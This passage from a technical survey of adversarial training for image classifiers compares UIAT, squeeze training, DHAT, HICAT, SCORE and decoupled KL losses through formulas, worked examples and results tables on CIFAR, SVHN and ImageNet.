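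To support the objection, Dong and colleagues split test images into a low-loss half and a high-loss half. In an adversarially trained network, stronger attacks reduced accuracy much more in the high-loss half. But images close to the decision boundary should fail first under any training method, so this does not show that matching their predictions does harm.

### How UIAT makes an inverse adversarial example

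An inverse adversarial example is an image changed within a small limit so that the network becomes more confident in the correct class. PGD can produce one if it moves down the loss instead of up:

$$\check{x}^{t+1} = \Pi\left(\check{x}^t - \alpha' \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_{\check{x}} L_{\text{inv}}(\check{x}^t, y)\right)$$

The limit is 4/255, half the limit of the training attack.

The loss $L_{\text{inv}}$ combines the cross-entropy with a comparison of features from the layer before the logits:

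$$L_{\text{inv}}(\check{x}, y) = -\log p_y(\check{x}) + \| h(\check{x}) - h(x) \|_1 - \| h(\check{x}) - h(x') \|_1$$

The term is the inverse example's feature distance from the original $x$ minus its distance from the attacked image $x'$, so minimising it keeps the inverse example's features close to those of $x$ and away from those of $x'$. Suppose one feature is 1.0 for the original and 0.2 for the attacked image. If it is 0.6 for the inverse example, it contributes 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. At 1.0 it contributes 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and at 1.5 it still contributes 0.5 − 1.3 = −0.8. The term therefore discourages features from moving towards the attacked image but does not limit how far they move the other way. Dong and colleagues write that it also prevents extremely confident predictions, but this does not follow from the formula alone.

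### One shared perturbation for each class

Inverse Adversarial Training (IAT) computes a separate inverse perturbation for every image, which takes several more passes through the network. Dong and colleagues used five steps of size 2/255. UIAT instead keeps one perturbation per class, adds it to every image of that class, and updates it with a single step of size 4/255 per batch.

Because this step is as large as the limit, the shared perturbation depends mostly on recent batches. If one of its colour values is at +4 and the next gradient points the other way, the value drops to 0, and another such step takes it to −4. A batch of 128 images contains about 13 from each CIFAR-10 class but only one or two from each CIFAR-100 class. On CIFAR-100, the perturbation may therefore suit the last few images better than the class as a whole.

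Each training step runs as follows:

1. Attack each image with ten steps of PGD on the cross-entropy, with a limit of 8/255.
2. Add the shared perturbation for its class to the original image.
3. Compute the network's prediction for the result, and use it to form the target $p^{(t)}$.
4. Update the shared perturbations with one step down $L_{\text{inv}}$.
5. Update the network with the loss below.

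$$-\log p_y(x') + \lambda \, D_{KL}\big(p^{(t)} \,\|\, p(x')\big)$$

For the first three quarters of training, the target is simply the prediction for the inverse example. From epoch 75 of 100, UIAT averages it with the image's earlier targets to reduce fluctuations:

$$p^{(t)} = 0.9\, p^{(t-1)} + 0.1\, p(\check{x})$$

If the old target was 0.6 and the network now predicts 0.9, the new target is 0.63. After ten epochs of predictions at 0.9, the target is only about 0.80.

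One-off UIAT, a variant that needs less computation, computes inverse examples only in epoch 80. Before then, it uses the predictions for the original images as targets. Afterwards, it keeps the predictions from epoch 80 as targets, without averaging.

### Results on three datasets

Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of about 100,000 photographs of house numbers. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

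| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.80% / 47.68% | 57.39% / 23.18% | 92.46% / 46.07% |
| TRADES | 82.45% / 48.88% | 54.36% / 23.14% | 90.63% / 52.62% |
| MART | 82.20% / 48.04% | 54.78% / 24.58% | 89.88% / 48.44% |
| UIAT | 85.01% / 49.11% | 59.55% / 25.73% | 93.28% / 52.45% |
| One-off UIAT | 84.98% / 49.05% | 60.01% / 25.45% | 93.14% / 52.49% |

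On CIFAR-10, UIAT has 2.56 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and about the same robustness. The result on SVHN is similar, with 2.65 points more clean accuracy and 0.17 points less robustness. UIAT clearly improves both only on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises by 5.19 points and robustness by 2.59.

As with LBGAT, UIAT's gain in robustness looks larger under PGD than under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, UIAT is 2.42 points more accurate than TRADES under 20-step PGD but only 0.23 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

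This affects Dong and colleagues' explanation of UIAT's success. They compared robust accuracy under 20-step PGD on the low-loss and high-loss halves of the test images, and found a gap of 73.6 points for TRADES and 69.4 for one-off UIAT. If these are the networks in the table, accuracy rose from about 15% to 20% on the high-loss half and stayed near 89% on the low-loss half. That agrees with the claim that UIAT mainly helps images the network classifies badly. But the overall lead over TRADES almost disappears under AutoAttack, so much of the gain on these images may disappear too.

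UIAT also trains faster than TRADES. On a ResNet-18, an epoch took 2.57 minutes with TRADES, 2.83 with IAT, 2.20 with UIAT and 1.96 with the one-off variant. On a WideResNet-34, UIAT took 14.77 minutes and TRADES 16.60. This is probably partly because UIAT, like AR-AT, uses the attack on the cross-entropy, which takes less computation.

### Which parts of UIAT matter

The ablation on CIFAR-10 starts from IAT without the feature term or averaging.

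| Version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbation for each image | 83.97% | 48.33% |
| Shared perturbation for each class | 85.19% | 47.63% |
| Shared + feature term | 85.11% | 48.47% |
| Shared + averaged targets | 84.85% | 48.83% |
| Shared + both (UIAT) | 85.01% | 49.11% |

Sharing the perturbation raises clean accuracy by 1.22 points and lowers robustness by 0.70. Adding the feature term and the averaging then raises robustness by more than this loss, with little effect on clean accuracy.

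The first row is only 0.17 points above plain adversarial training in clean accuracy, so nearly all of UIAT's gain over that baseline comes from sharing the perturbation rather than from inverse examples as such. Dong and colleagues suggest that a shared direction averages out the quirks of individual images. A shared perturbation also fits each image less well, so it probably raises the network's confidence less and leaves the target closer to the prediction for the original image.

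The results of the one-off variant cast further doubt on the original objection. For about 80 of its 100 epochs, it matches attacked images to the network's predictions for the originals, including the wrong ones. Yet on CIFAR-10 it finishes within 0.1 points of full UIAT on both measures. Either the wrong targets do little lasting damage, or 20 epochs with better ones undo it. Freezing the targets late in training, when robust overfitting usually begins, might also help by itself. In a 200-epoch run, one-off UIAT largely avoided the late fall in robustness seen with plain adversarial training.

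Dong and colleagues found that results varied greatly with the epoch at which they computed the inverse examples, and were better when it fell in the second half of training. Their ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the inverse examples, because it has no version that keeps UIAT's loss and averaging but takes every target from the original image.

Experiments with one-step attacks test the added term more directly, because only that term changes. Dong and colleagues added one-off UIAT to three fast training methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Clean accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.60 points for one method, from 48.24% to 49.84%, and by less than 0.2 points for the other two. UIAT did not prevent the collapse that one-step training is prone to. At 10/255, one of the methods had no robust accuracy with or without UIAT.

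### Less robust than TRADES above 8/255

Dong and colleagues also attacked one-off UIAT and TRADES with perturbation limits of up to 16/255. UIAT was more robust than TRADES up to the training limit of 8/255 and less robust above it. They acknowledge this trade-off and consider it reasonable because adversarial changes are supposed to be invisible.

One would expect this pattern if UIAT shortens the excessive margins that HAT targets, but Dong and colleagues did not measure margins, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

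Training against larger perturbations reverses the result. With a limit of 12/255, UIAT reached 79.50% clean accuracy and 34.32% under AutoAttack, compared with 79.37% and 31.84% for TRADES. At 16/255, UIAT was 3.12 points more robust than TRADES, but its clean accuracy was 0.60 points lower. UIAT therefore suits a defender who knows the size of the attack in advance.

### Squeeze training

Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) independently developed a related method in *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*. They easily found images with an unusually low loss, which they call "collaborative examples", around ordinary images. For a normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, small perturbations reduced the average test loss from about 0.2 to almost zero. It was harder to reduce the loss of adversarially trained networks this way, probably because their loss varies less around each image.

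This led Li and colleagues to train a network without attacks, where they only penalised the difference between its predictions for clean and collaborative images. Its accuracy under PGD was well above the near-zero level of normal training but far below that of TRADES, and it fell again late in training. Reducing the network's response to helpful changes evidently also reduces its response to harmful ones.

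Squeeze training combines both kinds of image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\check{x},\, x'} D\big(p(\check{x}), p(x')\big) \Big], \qquad p_y(\check{x}) \ge p_y(x) \ge p_y(x')$$

Here $D$ is the average of the KL divergences in the two orders, and both images stay within 8/255 of the original. At each step, the search picks the images with the lowest and highest loss from the original and the two current candidates, and updates them together so that their predictions differ more.

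Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.9 on the collaborative image, 0.7 on the original and 0.4 on the attacked one. The penalty compares 0.9 with 0.4 and comes to 0.65. Comparing the original with the attacked image, as TRADES does, would give only 0.19 by the same measure. The original image does not appear in the penalty, so nothing pulls its prediction directly towards the prediction on the attacked image.

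Because the TRADES attack ignores the label, it sometimes produces collaborative examples by accident. Li and colleagues found that these always made up less than half of the examples TRADES used, and that their share fell during training.

They averaged their main results over seven runs. The entries are clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a ResNet-18.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
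|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.41% / 49.37% | 57.94% / 24.71% | 90.20% / 49.51% |
| Squeeze training | 83.10% / 50.50% | 58.44% / 25.61% | 90.68% / 50.54% |

The gains are small but reliable. On CIFAR-10, for example, the 95% confidence intervals for robust accuracy extend less than 0.1 points either side of the averages. Li and colleagues also varied the weight $\beta$ for both methods, and squeeze training gave a better trade-off across the whole range. On a WideResNet-34-10, its advantage shrank to 0.12 points in clean accuracy and 0.60 points in robust accuracy.

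Compared with their TRADES networks, UIAT's published ResNet-18 has 2.60 points more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but is 0.26 points less robust. On CIFAR-100 it leads by 1.61 points in clean accuracy and 1.02 in robustness, whereas Dong and colleagues reported leads of 5.19 and 2.59 points. Most of that difference comes from the weaker TRADES baseline in Dong and colleagues' comparison.

Li and colleagues observed moderate gradient masking when the training attack and the training penalty used different losses. UIAT's attack maximises the cross-entropy, while its matching term is a KL divergence. This mismatch may partly explain why UIAT's lead is much smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD, although nobody has tested this.

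### Anti-adversaries as training images

UIAT and squeeze training use helpful perturbations to shape a target or a penalty. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (Zhou, Yang and Wu, 2023) instead applies helpful, "anti-adversarial" perturbations to some training images and adversarial ones to others, with a perturbation limit that varies from image to image. It weights the two kinds using meta-learning, in which a second optimisation adjusts the settings of the first.

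The theoretical analysis suggests that the mixture can treat classes more evenly and balance robustness against accuracy better than standard adversarial training. This claim applies to particular situations, such as training sets with wrong labels or far more images of some classes than others.

An anti-adversarial perturbation, which raises the probability of the labelled class, might reduce the influence of wrong labels. Cross-entropy pushes up the logit of the labelled class with strength $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives that class. Suppose a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.2. The push is then 0.8. An attack that lowers the probability to 0.05 increases the push to 0.95, so the wrong label has more influence. An anti-adversarial perturbation that raises the probability to 0.6 reduces the push to 0.4.

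### Do confident targets depend on the background?

A network can become more confident that a picture shows a sheep by responding more strongly to the sheep or to the grass around it. If it responds more strongly to the grass, a UIAT target would teach the robust network to rely on grass. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens and harms robustness and accuracy on new images.

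They used Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of an image that contribute most to a class's score. On photographs from a subset of ImageNet, they measured how much these regions overlapped with the foreground and background. As the inverse perturbation grew, the overlap with the background rose more in a UIAT network than in a plain adversarially trained one, while the overlap with the foreground was no better.

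Zhang and colleagues defined the foreground as the area with high class activation, not as the outline of the object, so the result shows only that attention moves to areas that mattered less before. These could include neglected parts of the object.

They also report that stronger inverse perturbations make UIAT overfit. As the limit on the perturbations' size rose from 4/255 to 12/255, the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images grew from 9.38 to 14.43 points. However, their main results give 7.92 points at 4/255, so the exact figures are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues treat this difference as a measure of how much a network relies on spurious cues, but any regulariser that limits overfitting can reduce it.

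### DHAT: subtracting the background's logits

Zhang and colleagues' method, Debiased High-Confidence Adversarial Training (DHAT), tries to remove the background's contribution from the target. It uses the Grad-CAM map of the original image to blank out the foreground of the inverse example, and passes what is left through the network. If $\check z$ are the logits for the whole inverse example and $\check z_B$ those for its background, the target is the softmax of

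$$\check z^* = \check z - \check z_B$$

DHAT adds the KL divergence between this target and the prediction for the attacked image to the adversarial training loss.

Suppose the logits for sheep, dog and bird are 5, 3 and 0 for the whole picture, and 2, 0 and 0 for the grass alone. Subtracting the grass logits leaves 3, 3 and 0, and the target probability for sheep falls from 0.88 to 0.49. If the grass was misleading, the new target correctly reflects that the animal's shape fits a sheep and a dog equally well, but if grass does make a sheep more likely, the target has lost useful evidence.

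The calculation assumes that the logits for an image are roughly the sum of those for its foreground and its background. Neural networks need not behave this way. An image with a blank patch in the middle is also unlike anything in the training set, so its logits may not measure the background's real contribution.

A second term rewards the network for making $\check z$ less parallel to $\check z_B$:

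$$-\left\| \check z - \frac{\check z \cdot \check z_B}{\|\check z_B\|^2}\, \check z_B \right\|$$

The vector inside the norm is $\check z$ minus its component along $\check z_B$. In the example, this component is (5, 0, 0) and the remainder is (0, 3, 0), whose length is 3. Doubling every logit doubles the length of the remainder, so the network can lower this term without changing its reliance on the background. Only the other loss terms prevent this. Very large logits can also weaken PGD, so AutoAttack is the better test here. On CIFAR-10, DHAT leads UIAT by 1.83 points under 20-step PGD and by 0.93 points under AutoAttack.

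### HICAT: deciding when the background helps

In June 2026, largely the same team revised the method in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They object that DHAT always subtracts the whole background, although some backgrounds help. They took 50 images from each ImageNet class and removed the backgrounds with SAM, a model that outlines objects. Accuracy fell markedly for many classes but changed little or improved for others.

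Their method, HICAT, subtracts only a fraction $w$ of the background's logits:

$$\check z^* = \check z - w\, \check z_B, \qquad w = \frac{1-g}{2}$$

The score $g$ runs from −1 for a harmful background to 1 for a helpful one. In the sheep example, $g = 0$ gives $w = 0.5$ and a target probability of 0.72, between the original 0.88 and DHAT's 0.49.

A small network learns to predict this score before adversarial training begins. To produce its training data, Luo and colleagues use a separate classifier and compare the probability of the correct class for the full image, $p$, with the probability after noise replaces the foreground, $p_B$. Their formula simplifies to

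$$b = \frac{p - p_B}{|p - p_B| + \xi}$$

where $\xi$ is a constant that prevents division by zero. If $\xi$ is tiny, $b$ is close to 1 whenever $p$ is larger than $p_B$, and close to −1 whenever it is smaller.

This score does not seem to measure what HICAT needs. If the classifier gives "sheep" a probability of 0.9 for the whole picture and 0.6 for the grass alone, the grass is a strong shortcut. But $b$ is close to 1, so HICAT would treat the background as helpful and subtract almost nothing. The score is negative only if the classifier is more confident without the sheep than with it. A positive score mainly shows that the foreground matters, which should be true of most images that the classifier recognises. The small network's predictions may be less extreme than these training scores, but they are based on the same definition.

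### Do the corrections work?

Both papers train WideResNet-28-10s. Each entry gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 82.94% / 52.17% | 57.65% / 29.03% | 62.64% / 40.18% |
| DHAT | 83.95% / 53.10% | 59.14% / 30.17% | 65.90% / 41.70% |
| HICAT | 85.92% / 54.56% | 62.38% / 31.24% | 67.12% / 42.85% |

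Each method improves on the one before it on every measure. The difference between robust accuracy on training and test images also shrinks on CIFAR-10, from 7.92 points for UIAT to 3.51 for DHAT and 2.86 for HICAT. Luo and colleagues report that an epoch of HICAT takes about 3% longer than one of UIAT on this architecture, not counting a short preparation stage.

However, the UIAT baseline's clean accuracy is two points below the 85.01% that Dong and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 with the much smaller ResNet-18, although a larger network should normally do better. DHAT's 83.95% is also below that figure. On a ResNet-18, the complete HICAT has 79.28% clean and 50.25% robust accuracy, which is 5.73 points less clean accuracy and 1.14 points more robust accuracy than Dong and colleagues' UIAT. These results do not show that either correction improves on UIAT's original trade-off.

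On ResNet-18, HICAT's clean accuracy, its 57.21% accuracy under ten-step PGD and its AutoAttack accuracy are identical to the figures Zhang and colleagues published for the complete DHAT. Two different methods are very unlikely to match to the second decimal place on three measures, so at least one set of figures is doubtful.

The best evidence for adjusting the subtraction comes from a test on the WideResNet. With the score fixed at zero for every image, HICAT had 83.51% clean accuracy and 52.99% under AutoAttack. Using one average score per class raised these to 84.62% and 53.73%, and using a separate score for each image raised them to 85.92% and 54.56%. The adjustment clearly helps in this experiment, but the reason is uncertain because of the formula for the score.

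More accurate outlines of the foreground also helped. When Luo and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM with SAM, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 87.42% and robust accuracy to 56.10%. This supports the idea that separating the object from the background matters, but SAM takes much more computation.

HICAT also tolerates stronger inverse perturbations. All the methods in the comparison did best when these were limited to about 4/255. With a limit of 16/255, UIAT's accuracy fell to roughly 40.5%, while HICAT kept more than 52% under AutoAttack. In a separate test with attacks of up to 24/255, HICAT was more robust than UIAT, DHAT and MART at every size. That test did not include TRADES, which overtook UIAT above 8/255.

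## SCORE and decoupled KL: changing how the difference between outputs is measured

UIAT and its successors change the target that the attacked image's prediction has to match. Two other lines of work keep the structure of the TRADES loss and change how it measures the difference between predictions. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) replaces the KL divergence with the squared difference between probabilities. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, by Jiequan Cui (the first author of the LBGAT paper) and others, splits the KL divergence into two parts and modifies both the gradients and the weights of one part.

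### When the true class probabilities change within the limit

A photograph may be so blurred that it could show either a dog or a cat. Its true class probabilities, written $\pi(x)$ here, are the shares of dogs and cats among all photographs that look exactly like it. Suppose they are 0.9 and 0.1 for the original and 0.7 and 0.3 for a slightly blurrier version within the perturbation limit. Pang and colleagues write the usual robust error as

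$$\mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'} D_{KL}\big(\pi(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big)$$

This compares the network's prediction for the changed image with the true probabilities for the original. A network that gives the true probabilities for both versions has an error of 0.12, while one that answers 0.9 and 0.1 for both has none, although it is wrong about the blurrier version. Pang and colleagues argue that this definition makes networks too smooth and is an essential reason for the trade-off. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, compares both sets of probabilities at the same point:

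$$\mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'} D_{KL}\big(\pi(x') \,\|\, p(x')\big)$$

A network that gives the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero, the lowest possible value. It also minimises the expected cross-entropy on clean images, so the two objectives no longer conflict. In a one-dimensional problem with 60,000 samples, a network trained on the usual robust error converged to probabilities that differed from the true ones, while a network trained on SCORE came close to them.

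However, robust accuracy depends only on the most probable class. Pang and colleagues assume that this class stays the same within the perturbation limit, in which case the true probabilities are also optimal under the usual test. The assumption fails in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where the attack moves the weak features to values typical of the other class, which then becomes the most probable. Predicting the true probabilities there gives a SCORE of zero and more than 99% clean accuracy, but very low robust accuracy, so SCORE removes the trade-off in this problem only by no longer counting these changes in prediction as errors. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) similarly separates correctness at every nearby point from consistency around a correctly classified one, and finds correctness harder to achieve when the data are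 uncertain.

### From SCORE to squared error

Training on SCORE requires knowing how the true probabilities change with the pixels. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this with a generative model, but the estimates were too noisy, so they derived a bound instead. Let $R_D$ be the usual robust error and $S_D$ the SCORE when a distance $D$ replaces the KL divergence. If $D$ is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, then

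$$|R_D - C| \;\le\; S_D \;\le\; R_D + C$$

where $C$ is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the limit. For the blurred photograph, the Euclidean distance between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) is 0.28, so $C = 0.28$. The truthful network has $R_D = 0.28$ and $S_D = 0$, and the constant one has $R_D = 0$ and $S_D = 0.28$. Lowering a large robust error reduces the upper bound on SCORE, but pushing it below $C$ eventually forces SCORE up again. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain robust overfitting, though they do not consider the explanation conclusive.

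The KL divergence is not a distance in this sense. Plain distances trained poorly, so Pang and colleagues extended the bound to increasing convex functions of a distance and chose the squared error. With this change, the TRADES loss becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \| e_y - p(x) \|_2^2 + \beta \max_{x'} \| p(x) - p(x') \|_2^2 \Big]$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For predictions of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the squared difference is 0.18, close to the KL divergence of 0.21. ALP and LBGAT also use squared error, but on logits instead of probabilities.

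The derivation does not explain why this loss should work better. Since $C$ does not depend on the network, minimising the upper bound means minimising the usual robust error. The new loss still rewards identical predictions for $x$ and $x'$, which Pang and colleagues object to. Any gain must come from other properties of the squared error.

One such property is a smaller gradient on badly misclassified images. With two classes and a probability $p$ for the correct one, the gradient with respect to the gap between the logits has size $1-p$ for cross-entropy and $4p(1-p)^2$ for squared error. Both are 0.5 at $p = 0.5$, but at $p = 0.05$ they are 0.95 and 0.18. Pang and colleagues also note that the logarithm in the KL divergence may concentrate the gradient on images that the network has not learned. Squared error thus has the opposite emphasis to MART, and resembles RAAT's weaker attack on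 images that the network already misclassifies.

### What squared error changes in the results

Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 without extra data and averaged five runs. Clipping applies a threshold to the loss values during training.

| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Plain adversarial training | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
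| Plain adversarial training | Squared error, clipped | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |
| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75% | 49.57% |

In TRADES, squared error raises clean accuracy by 2.03 points and leaves robustness about the same. Lowering $\beta$ to get the same gain would probably have reduced robustness. In the original TRADES experiments of Zhang and colleagues, reducing $\beta$ from 5 to 3 raised clean accuracy by a similar amount but lowered accuracy under PGD by about a point. In plain adversarial training, squared error improves robustness instead, by 1.02 points.

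The learning rates also differed, at 0.1 for the KL runs and 0.05 for the others. A separate test of plain adversarial training shows that this difference does not explain the gain in robustness. With a learning rate of 0.05 for both losses, squared error gave 83.38% clean accuracy and 54.01% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 83.21% and 51.52% for KL.

Larger experiments added weight averaging, a different activation function and a million generated images. The KL baseline in this table is an earlier network by Rebuffi and others. Pang and colleagues followed its recipe but halved the batch size and the number of epochs. All the networks are WideResNet-28-10s.

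| Loss | CIFAR-10 clean / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL baseline | 85.97% / 60.73% | 59.18% / 30.81% |
| Squared error, $\beta = 6$ | 86.64% / 60.78% | not listed |
| Squared error, $\beta = 4$ | 87.89% / 61.11% | 61.94% / 31.21% |
| Squared error, $\beta = 3$ | 88.60% / 60.89% | 63.12% / 31.01% |
| Squared error, $\beta = 2$ | 89.28% / 60.13% | not listed |

Most of the robustness comes from the generated images and the rest of the recipe. The KL baseline beats a much larger WideResNet-70-16 trained without generated images, which has 57.14% accuracy under AutoAttack. The gain in clean accuracy depends heavily on $\beta$. If the baseline used the default $\beta$ of 6, switching to squared error at the same $\beta$ adds only 0.67 points on CIFAR-10, and lowering $\beta$ to 3 adds another 1.96. Pang and colleagues did not train KL networks at the lower values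 of $\beta$ with this recipe, so part of the improvement may come from using a smaller $\beta$ with more data.

### The KL divergence as two losses

The decoupled KL paper starts from the gradients. Let $z$ and $p$ be the logits and probabilities for the clean image, and $z'$ and $p'$ those for the attacked one. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the attacked logit $z'_i$ is $p'_i - p_i$. With respect to the clean logit $z_i$, it is

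$$\sum_j p_i p_j \big[ (z_i - z_j) - (z'_i - z'_j) \big]$$

This is the gradient of a squared error on the gaps between logits, in which each pair of classes has the weight $p_i p_j$. The following loss therefore has the same gradients as the KL divergence when $\alpha = \beta = 1$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{4} \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{sg}(p_i p_j) \Big( (z_i - z_j) - \mathrm{sg}(z'_i - z'_j) \Big)^2 \;-\; \beta \sum_i \mathrm{sg}(p_i) \log p'_i$$

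As in AR-AT, sg is a stop-gradient, so the squared error changes only the clean prediction. The cross-entropy uses the clean probabilities as soft labels and changes only the prediction for the attacked input.

In the earlier example, the clean prediction was (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the attacked prediction was (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

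| Pair of classes | Gap, clean | Gap, attacked | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.25 | −0.22 | 1.48 | 0.14 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.95 | 1.39 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.69 | 1.61 | −0.92 | 0.02 |

Each pair occurs twice in the sum, so the squared error comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.14 \times 1.48^2 + 0.07 \times 0.56^2 + 0.02 \times 0.92^2\big) = 0.17$$

The cross-entropy is 1.01. Their total of 1.18 differs from the KL divergence of 0.21, but only the gradients have to agree. Gradient descent moves the logits in these directions:

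| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logits, from the squared error | −0.25 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Attacked logits, from the cross-entropy | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |

If class 1 is correct, the squared error makes a correct clean prediction less confident. TRADES also includes a cross-entropy term on the clean image, which raises the class 1 logit by 0.30, but at a TRADES weight of 6, the squared error lowers that logit by 1.47. AR-AT uses a stop-gradient to block this kind of change.

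### Two changes to the loss

The stop-gradient on the attacked logits matters most when the target comes from a frozen network, as in ordinary knowledge distillation. The target logits cannot change either, so the squared error has no effect. Cui et al. removed this stop-gradient, which lets the squared error also change the attacked prediction. In the example, this adds 0.25 to the movement of the attacked image's first logit, bringing it to 0.55. The clean logits move as before.

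They also changed the weights. If the network misclassifies a clean image of class 1 as (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the largest weight, 0.18, falls on the pair of wrong classes. The improved loss instead uses the average prediction $\bar p$ for all training images of the correct class:

$$\frac{\alpha}{4} \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{sg}(\bar p_i \bar p_j) \Big( (z_i - z_j) - (z'_i - z'_j) \Big)^2 \;-\; \beta \sum_i \mathrm{sg}(p_i) \log p'_i$$

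If the class average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the pair of wrong classes has a weight of only 0.02.

Before averaging, the method divides the logits by a temperature of 4, which makes the probabilities more even. A single prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.43, 0.31, 0.26). The weights of the three pairs change from 0.14, 0.07 and 0.02 to 0.13, 0.11 and 0.08, so the least likely pair counts for much more.

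### Which change helps on CIFAR-100

The ablation uses TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation and a perturbation limit that grows during training. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later added the row that separates smoothed weights from class averages.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decomposed form with the same gradients | 62.54% | 30.20% |
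| + squared error changes both outputs | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| + smoothed weights from each image | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| + smoothed weights from class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The KL divergence and its decomposed form have identical gradients, so the difference between their results roughly indicates the random variation. Letting the squared error change both outputs adds only 0.15 points of clean accuracy and 0.22 of robustness, about as much as this variation. Such a small gain is plausible because both predictions already receive gradients in TRADES. In distillation on ImageNet, where the target is fixed, the same change raised the student's accuracy from 71.03% to 71.60% in the later paper and to 71.80% in the original.

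Smoothing the weights accounts for most of the gain in robustness and about half of the gain in clean accuracy. Using class averages without smoothing (a temperature of 1) reduced clean accuracy to 59.99%, nearly three points below the KL baseline, although robust accuracy was 31.35%.

The final CIFAR-100 loss also changes the balance between the two parts, using $\alpha = 20$ and $\beta = 5$ to give the squared error four times as much weight relative to the cross-entropy as it has in the KL divergence. The ablation does not isolate the effect of this change. Raising $\alpha$ from 12 to 24 lowered clean accuracy from 67.52% to 65.14%, as expected if the squared error pulls clean predictions towards attacked ones.

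The size of the gain in clean accuracy is also uncertain. The original paper reports 65.76% in the ablation but 63.40% in its tests with other attacks, both with 31.91% under AutoAttack. The gain over the KL baseline is therefore either 2.89 or 0.53 points.

The gain in robustness is more consistent. It is 1.62 points under AutoAttack and 0.71 under 20-step PGD, whereas gradient masking usually produces a larger gain under PGD. Unlike UIAT, the improved loss also remains more robust than TRADES at every perturbation limit tested, up to 12/255.

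### Augmentation and generated images

AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of image transformations, improved the results further. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack. Networks trained with generated images are WideResNet-28-10s, and the others are WideResNet-34-10s.

| Data | Baseline | Improved KL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 62.87% / 30.29% | 65.76% / 31.91% |
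| CIFAR-100 with AutoAugment | no matched run | 66.08% / 32.53% |
| CIFAR-100 + 50 million generated images | 72.58% / 38.83% | 73.85% / 39.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.36% / 56.17% | 84.80% / 57.09% |
| CIFAR-10 with AutoAugment | no matched run | 85.20% / 57.62% |
| CIFAR-10 + 20 million generated images | 92.44% / 67.31% | 92.16% / 67.75% |

The comparisons with generated images best isolate the effect of the loss, because Cui and colleagues kept an existing recipe and replaced only the KL term. On CIFAR-100, the new loss adds 1.27 points of clean accuracy and 0.35 of robustness. They report gains of 1.07 and 0.54 points, respectively, for the later version of the loss. The generated images and their training recipe have a much larger effect, raising the KL baseline by 9.71 points of clean accuracy and 8.54 of robustness.

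On CIFAR-10, the improved loss gains robustness but no clean accuracy. The baseline without generated images is adversarial weight perturbation alone, so that comparison also includes the effect of the growing perturbation limit. (The original paper's text gives 85.31% clean accuracy for the improved loss instead of the table's 84.80%, but this is still slightly below the baseline.)

### Why matching logits can work better than the KL divergence

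The decomposition suggests why LBGAT might benefit from squared error on logits. If LBGAT used the KL divergence from the clean network's predictions, the squared-error part of the divergence would train only the clean network, and the robust network would receive only the gradient $p'_i - p_i$, which is tiny for unlikely classes. LBGAT's squared error trains the robust network directly and weights all classes equally.

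The weights connect the two losses. If every pair had a weight of 1 and $d_i$ were the difference between the two logits for class $i$, the squared error on the gaps would be

$$\frac{1}{4} \sum_{i,j} (d_i - d_j)^2 = \frac{K}{2} \sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2$$

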